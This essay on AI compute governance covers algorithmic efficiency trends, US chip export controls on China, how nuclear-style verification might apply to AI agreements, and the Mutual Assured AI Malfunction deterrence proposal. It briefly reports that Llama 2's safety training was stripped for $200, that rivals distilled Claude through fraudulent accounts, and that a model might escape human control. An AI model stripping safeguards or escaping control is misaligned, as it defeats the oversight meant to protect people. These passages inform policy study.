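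Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶ / *g*² in two years. That is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if *g* is 3, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ if *g* is 6.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3, based on the falling price of running open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute later developers need to match a level others have already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but he says this guess might change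 from day to day.

The table applies some of these figures to the 10²⁶ FLOP example, using H100 chips throughout. Better chips would lower the numbers further.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the figure | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
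| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 60× | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²² | 12 |

After two years, a control regime would still be looking for large industrial sites at the low end, but for a couple of servers at the high end.

The estimates are poor because they are based on poor data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get near-perfect scores on the tests used to compare them. Some trend lines are based on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its simplest method, used carelessly, could give an estimated improvement of 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into one that reasons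 through problems.

Researchers also dispute where the gains come from, which matters for chip controls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help mainly in large training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 10²³ the gain would be more than 20,000-fold. If that is right, developers with few chips benefit least from new algorithms, and controls should last longer than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and good data would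 help small developers too.

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, and new research will not reduce it sixfold each year, to about 220 grams after two years. The nearest nuclear parallel to such an improvement is the centrifuge, which made enrichment plants smaller and harder to find than the older gaseous diffusion plants, but inspectors had decades to adjust.

Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier moves too. Training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year, so in two years the largest run might use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Chip controls could still keep a country behind that frontier while it caught up with today's. This is a good answer to worries about a rival's relative strength, but a weak one to worries about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because that ability stays just as dangerous after better models appear. Specialised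 models can also be dangerous with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

Barnett accepts the problem and proposes restricting research itself, including work on general AI capabilities and on spreading a training run over many small sites. Governments would track leading researchers and interview them regularly. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and Szilard's experience in 1939 shows how easily one uncooperative laboratory can defeat such restrictions. Barnett also concedes that compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

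### Getting the model without the chips

So far this section has considered people who train their own models, but a country can avoid most of the cost of training by obtaining the weights of a model that someone else has trained. Sastry and colleagues point out that leaked bomb designs, by contrast, have not given anyone a bomb, because the recipients still needed the fissile material.

The simplest way around chip controls is to download an open-weight model, which is legal. Nuclear suppliers have never made enriched uranium freely available in this way. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. Researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the method. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, at about three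 months on average in October 2025. If the gap is anything like that short, chip controls delay access to a given level of capability only until a company with enough chips releases the weights of a comparable model.

Model weights can also be stolen. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began offering it to approved researchers. Nobody can undo a leak like that, and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. Barnett concludes that controls must prevent dangerous models from being trained at all.

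The most disputed route is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. The technique is ordinary. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the training compute. The dispute is over distilling a model without its developer's permission. In January 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

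These accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The DistilBERT figures are a poor guide because its developers had full access to the larger model, while an outside customer sees only its answers. Still, distillation gives a developer with few chips some benefit from a rival's larger supply. To stop it, companies would have to police their own customers, and export controls on hardware do not help with that.

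### How the American export rules have fared

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but has often changed the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the early restrictions. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for exports of chips like the H20, and RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that this led to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia. A few months later the government cleared the H20 for sale again. The Biden administration had published an AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 that sorted importing countries into three tiers, but the government never enforced it. A September 2025 rule extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that six weeks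 later, after trade talks with China, the government suspended this rule for a year.

The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had come to fear that strict controls were speeding up China's own chip industry, and hoped that selling older chips would slow it down. The conditions included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Nuclear suppliers have also sometimes put trade ahead of non-proliferation, as when they exempted India in 2008.

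China then declined most of the chips it was offered. By May 2026 Washington had reportedly cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says they held back after guidance from their government. Beijing wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about a week.

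On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 was by then two generations behind the company's best chips, and that the US government had never agreed to let China buy the generation in between.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power. The rules stopped them from buying the best chips, but the industry took the rules to allow using chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), one speaker estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Countries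 can also buy enrichment as a service, but they receive fuel that inspectors can count, whereas a company that rents chips can download a finished model.

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

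Training a 10²⁶ FLOP model on 750 H100s would take about 14 years today. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, it would take less than five months. The limit would therefore have to fall every year or so to keep the same effect.

The rule may also run into legal trouble. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over such services. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, and China has its own chokepoint in gallium, germanium and antimony. Its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States was due to end the same month, according to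 NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same day. A single developer with 140,000 smuggled chips could do three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

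### How much time have the controls bought?

Export controls on chips have clearly hurt Chinese AI developers, but nobody has measured the delay well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. But without the controls, Chinese developers might have trailed by just as much, drawn level, or gone ahead. The gap also reflects smuggled and rented chips, distillation, and controls that kept changing.

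If controls leave a Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute of its American rivals, and that amount stays fixed, the developer can match a given model once algorithms have become ten times as efficient. That takes about two years if efficiency triples every year, 15 months if it rises sixfold, and seven months if it rises sixtyfold. If the developer also adds chips, it catches up sooner. By this rough calculation, a delay of several months to two years for any given model seems plausible, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the rate of efficiency gains, the least certain number in the calculation.

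The controls may have done more to limit how widely China can use AI than how good its best models are. Training one model takes a few months on one large cluster, while serving hundreds of millions of users, or running many thousands of AI agents at once, takes chips all year. However, Chinese firms have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests that it will accept a shortage now to become independent later. If it succeeds, Washington will no longer be able to impose this delay alone, and any limit on Chinese computing will need China's consent.

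## Could an AI agreement be verified as nuclear agreements are?

If a limit on computing needs China's consent, each side also needs a way to check the other. IAEA safeguards are an imperfect guide because they apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had the harder task of letting each other check their most important weapons without revealing how to destroy them.

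### How the superpowers checked each other

Moscow had rejected inspections for fear of spying, so the United States and the Soviet Union verified the missile limits of 1972 from outside each other's territory, using satellites, radar and other state-owned sensors. Negotiators call these national technical means. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), START I and New START added declarations and inspections. Each side told the other where its missiles were and reported when it destroyed any. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the treaties allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, and inspectors mostly counted items and measured their length. Serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. Under New START, the host opened the front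 end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one, the SS-25. Experts built an instrument to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

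Nuclear tests needed a different method, a network of 337 facilities that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty it was built to verify has never taken effect.

Inspectors visited only the missile sites that the other side had declared, and governments relied on satellites and spies to find secret missiles. Even so, Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with inspections. About five years after Russia began developing a missile, the United States accused it of breaking the INF Treaty. Five years after the accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so the warning probably came in time to matter. But neither side is thought to have tried the worst violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed,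 so nobody knows how well the system would have caught it.

Verification this thorough is unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. In another analysis, the Centre (2026) scored treaties on the intensity of their verification and gave START I 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. It concluded that the politics of the negotiations explains the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does.

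### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no seismologist had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

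Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control:

- Access that reassures one side also shows it things the other wants to hide. This is Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare.
- Better monitoring technology can also mean better spying. Software that spots a forbidden training run could use the same data to work out a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply.
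- Science cannot settle how much certainty is enough. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity really does muffle the shock, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying.

He thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The INF negotiations, in which Washington scaled back its own demands for access, show that governments can break this cycle.

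### What inspectors would need to find out

Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China under which each side must declare any training run above a certain amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement is meant to warn each side of what the other is doing without capping what either may build. Verifying even this modest agreement requires knowing where the large clusters of chips are and whether anyone is running more computation on them than they admit. Verifying an agreement on dangerous models would also require knowing what a model can do and whether its owner deploys it as agreed.

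*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work was what the operator claimed, and rule out undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres. The paper deals only with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

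Even if inspectors could perfectly verify a compute limit, the limit might not prevent dangerous models. They might prove that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train without showing that it is safe, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. They point out that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in EU law without a full parliamentary vote. Rival states would find such updates harder to make, because each one would reopen negotiations between them.

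### Counting chips

A register of chips would work much like the missile declarations. Manufacturers would record each AI chip's serial number, and owners would report where it was and when they sold or scrapped it. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were where their owners had reported.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip at a site. Suppose that 1% of the registered chips are missing. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being in its place, so the chance that 300 random checks find every chip in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with its most sensitive material. The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of chips missing and almost not at all on the size of the site.

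| Share of registered chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Inspectors would need to check only a manageable number of chips. Suppose the world had 15 million H100s, all on a register, and the 43,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP went missing. Checking just over 1,000 randomly chosen chips from the register would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

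But the checks cannot detect an undeclared site, because the sample includes only registered chips. Even inspecting every registered chip would not find the unregistered ones. Nuclear safeguards had the same gap in Iraq.

A register of AI chips has to begin at the factory, so that inspectors can compare the chips made with the chips declared. It would reveal how much computing power each country and company has, which some would rather keep secret. The record-keeping is simple enough to start now, but much of the work would be tracing chips sold before the register existed.

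### Watching from outside

Satellite images and electricity records can show that a large data centre exists and how busy it is, but they show little about what it is computing. These methods are available today, and a government can use some of them without asking permission.

Satellite images work badly if a developer spreads a training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

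Andersson Sundén and colleagues give remote monitoring a larger role. In their data on 33 treaties, international inspectorates use it eight or nine times as often as governments that inspect each other. The researchers propose a global network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and automatically triggers an inspection when it detects an unusual pattern. Inspections would be automatic because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. This would help keep them from going unused for long, as the chemical weapons regime's challenge inspections did. It would also produce false alarms, since a surge in power use may only mean that a new product is popular.

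Data collected remotely seem less intrusive than site visits, but they build up over time. Daley warns that a rival could combine them with information about a company's hiring, publications and shipments to estimate when it will finish its next model. A government also has to consider that better software might later extract more from the records it hands over.

### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Staffing could be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a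 leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Inspectors would see a data center's layout, network and security, and might learn which customers it serves. As in nuclear inspections, hosts could limit what they learn by covering equipment, escorting them and checking their instruments. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, the monitors stayed outside. But covering a chip does not help with the main difficulty, which is that inspectors cannot tell what it is computing by looking at it.

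One partial solution is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that have fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not see any code. The method looks feasible with small changes to existing equipment, though it would also hinder legitimate training.

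### Records of what the chips did

An operator could also log every job its chips run, so that inspectors can work out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden run. Researchers call this compute accounting.

A data centre with 200,000 H100s has 73 million chip-days available in a year, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 3.9 million. To rule out such a run, the operator has to account convincingly for about 95% of those chip-days. If better algorithms make a run one-sixth the size just as dangerous, the operator has to account for more than 99%. More efficient algorithms therefore make the accounting harder, even if the inspectors and chips stay the same.

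The inspectors also have to know that the log is accurate. They could rerun parts of some declared jobs and compare the results. This requires the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so the rerun would have to take place in a small cluster that both sides trust and guard. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among what still has to be built.

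Other researchers want to record physical evidence as the work happens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the data moving in and out of a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare it with the log. The design is still schematic. The gateway would hold a record of extremely sensitive traffic, and both sides would have to trust that it neither leaked data nor left any out.

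Electrical measurements expose less, because they contain no code or user data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether such signals can identify the work a chip is doing. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea with measurements of electric current from an Nvidia H200 fitted with sensors. The recordings covered training, serving users and work unrelated to AI, and some of the training was hidden within work declared as serving users. This is the right problem to study, but results from an instrumented chip in a research project may not carry over to a data centre run by a government that wants to deceive. Scher and Thiergart expected power measurements to be unreliable against such an opponent, unless inspectors could briefly see the code to learn what each job's power use normally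 looks like.

### Monitors built into the chip

A chip could keep its own log in a form that shows any tampering. It could also confirm its rough location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave less room for error than any other method. Some of the components already exist. For example, Nvidia chips offer Confidential Computing, which can run approved code without revealing the data to the other party.

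Companies designed these features for ordinary security, and the features may not withstand a government that possesses the chip. If someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, the chip can report a false location. An inspected country would also have to trust the manufacturer. The Chinese government is reportedly already wary of chips handled by Americans, and an American-designed monitor inside every chip would give it more reason to be wary.

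A separate security processor beside the chip might suit both sides better, because they could examine it together. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. They did not estimate how long it would take to get it adopted politically. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still expected a determined cheat to get around both built-in and external devices until research advanced substantially.

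### What the model can do

Checking a model's abilities requires a different kind of evidence. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can compare with an objective standard. Inspectors could use a neutron detector to distinguish two missiles, but they have no instrument for determining whether a model will prove harmful. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet found evidence that the whole field would accept.

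Developers rely instead on evaluations, which test how well a model performs particular tasks, and on red-teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" under which countries would test each other's models. The name comes from a treaty that let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Testing a public model exposes few secrets, but testing a military one could reveal, for example, that it can find mobile missile launchers.

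Inspectors would need proof that they were testing the model in use. Confidential computing could help by showing that the weights match. Even then, the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Tests can therefore provide useful evidence that a model is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

Deployment is even harder to check, because inspectors would need to know about every copy in use. One approach is to keep the weights inside a guarded data centre and monitor everything that leaves it. This cannot work for an open-weight model, and it would not help much with weapons. Hickey notes that an inspector can look at a missile but would struggle to confirm which model a weapon normally runs, because its owner can easily change the software.

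### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and some of them may reveal it. However, the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for sixteen years before its first defector revealed it. Baker finds that inspectors learned of undeclared nuclear sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran more from foreign intelligence than from the IAEA's own analysis.

An AI agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff. These measures need no new technology, and a source can reveal a data centre that is on nobody's register. Scher and Thiergart expect such programmes to work well. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A programme that accepts only private reports on specific violations would limit the loss of commercial secrets. It would still need to protect sources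 from their own government, which is hardest in the countries where rivals would most like to have sources.

### Is the difficulty one that nuclear inspectors have already met?

Baker gives a cautiously hopeful answer. He considers treaties on very large training runs, with monitoring features built into the chips, and compares the likely objections with those that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- *Secrecy.* Countries may not want to disclose where their data centres are. But nearly every country has disclosed its civil nuclear sites, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.
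- *Cost.* By his rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022, less than a third of the estimated cost of one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.
- *Lack of precedent.* The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more.

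He concludes that two preparations would reduce the difficulty of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system with the authority to expand.

The comparison on cost is persuasive. The one on secrecy depends heavily on the first preparation, which assumes a solution to the hardest technical problem. Baker was also lead author of the 2025 RAND paper, and its long list of unsolved problems shows how much of that work remained. Another weakness of his method is that it compares each obstacle with a nuclear case where negotiators overcame something similar, but an AI treaty would face all the obstacles in one negotiation, about a technology that changes faster than missiles did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues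 note that chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Hickey uses the INF Treaty to show what an agreement should regulate. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. Both sides considered them destabilising, and each was fairly confident that it could recognise the other's. General-purpose AI models can't be sorted into military and civilian in this way, because the same model can help a customer-service department or an intelligence agency. Hickey suggests measuring the problem by how much military ability rises when civilian models improve. If a 10% civilian improvement brought a 10% military one, outsiders could hardly separate the two. He thought the ratio was low in 2024, because armies had adopted few general-purpose models, and expected it to rise.

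He therefore thinks limiting the weapons that use AI is more practical than limiting the models themselves. Inspectors could count drones or missiles much as they counted SS-20s. Such limits would not address dangers that don't involve these weapons, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen or that escapes human control.

NIPP, a defence think tank in Virginia, rejects the whole approach (NIPP 2026). It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and calls it a "category error" to count and cap it as arms controllers do with weapons. In its view, countries are really competing over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against treating a model like a warhead, but a weaker one against a rule on very large training runs, because inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity these require. The objection does explain why governments may refuse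 such a rule, since the computing power it would limit also supports their economies.

### When the tools are not ready

Governments that do not trust the available monitoring would have to accept cruder methods. Barnett suggests that they could let each other see all the work their chips are doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A country that switched off its chips would also lose the economic benefit of running its existing models, which would make restraint much more expensive.

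## Would mutual deterrence restrain a race for advanced AI?

Deterrence needs neither inspectors nor a treaty, so it might restrain rivals who cannot agree on how to check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and many people attribute this to each side's ability to destroy the other. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the United States and China from racing to superintelligence. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would be meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence. In that respect, sabotage looks more like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 than the Cold War standoff.

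### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends on each side having a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. The number of warheads that would survive matters more than the number a country owns. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who work on technology and national security, described the main ways countries protect these weapons. The United States spreads its warheads among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks.

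A threat to retaliate also has to be credible. Few people doubt that a country would hit back after a nuclear attack, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant ally is harder to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose takes a step that might get out of hand. Kluth applies Schelling's phrase to the AI race in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

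Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 to a government and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000. Starting the war deliberately would be absurd. But a military alert with a 0.05% chance of leading to war carries an average loss of only 5, so the government may order one if it expects the other side to back down. The other side can do the same, and the risk rises until someone gives way. Winter-Levy says a "balance of nerves" decides such contests more than the balance of power does. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over anything Russia would risk nuclear escalation to keep.

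Strategists call a standoff crisis-stable if neither side would gain by striking first, even when war looks likely. If each side's missiles could destroy the other's on the ground, both would have a reason to shoot first, and each would know that the other had one. Leaders whose weapons are safe can wait. The odd result is that a standoff is more stable when both sides protect their weapons but leave their cities exposed. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country might be tempted to strike first if it could then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left.

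Deterrence restrains countries that have nuclear weapons, while non-proliferation limits how many countries have them. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs that might have to deter each other. President Kennedy feared there would be 25 such states, which would have made 300 pairs, although most of those pairs would have had no quarrel. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might be safer, because the bomb makes governments cautious. Scott Sagan, his best-known critic, replied that the armed forces that handle the weapons make mistakes, whatever their leaders intend.

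### The near-accidents

Several such mistakes happened during the Cold War. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

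During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a worse accident nearly happened. American ships dropped small charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member said that the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it, though others on board remembered the incident less dramatically.

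Defenders of MAD can point out that people caught each error in time, and that fear of nuclear war made them careful. Critics think the superpowers were lucky. The absence of a nuclear war cannot settle this, because even if the risk had been 1% a year from 1959 to 2026, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding one. That risk would be intolerable over a few centuries. A version of MAD for AI would copy a system that may have been much more dangerous than it looked.

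### The proposal for mutual AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for mutual deterrence in AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose deterring rivals, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and staying competitive. They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

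The argument for mutual deterrence starts from the belief that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. It might invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, or even make their nuclear forces useless. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. According to the argument, other governments would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no government would try for a monopoly.

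MAIM includes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious responses that gives the other side a chance to back down at each step. It runs from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks and, at the top, wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. The idea of using force against AI projects predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM could begin without one.

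Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals are already moving towards mutual deterrence, but that it will be dangerous unless governments manage it. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that countries should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

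### What a government has to lose

A government tempted to make a bid for superintelligence has to weigh the prize against the chance of being stopped. Let success be worth V, the chance of being stopped be q, and the loss if that happens be L. On average, the bid is worth (1 − q)V − qL. If giving up costs nothing, the government should give up when

q > V / (V + L)

If V is 100 and L is 10,000, representing nuclear destruction, a chance of retaliation just over 1% is enough to deter. If L is 20, representing a lost project, the chance has to exceed 83%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why MAD can work despite a lot of doubt about whether anyone would retaliate, while MAIM cannot.

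Giving up a bid does cost something, however. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary: a government that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If giving up costs H, the condition becomes

q > (V + H) / (V + L)

When H equals L, the right-hand side is 1, and even certain sabotage would not deter anyone. The government might as well try.

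| Illustrative case, with V = 100 | Cost of giving up (H) | Loss if stopped (L) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear destruction | 0 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Lost project | 0 | 20 | 83% |
| Lost project, giving up only the riskiest method | 5 | 20 | 88% |
| Lost project, giving up the whole programme | 20 | 20 | Impossible |
| Lost project and wider punishment | 20 | 100 | 60% |

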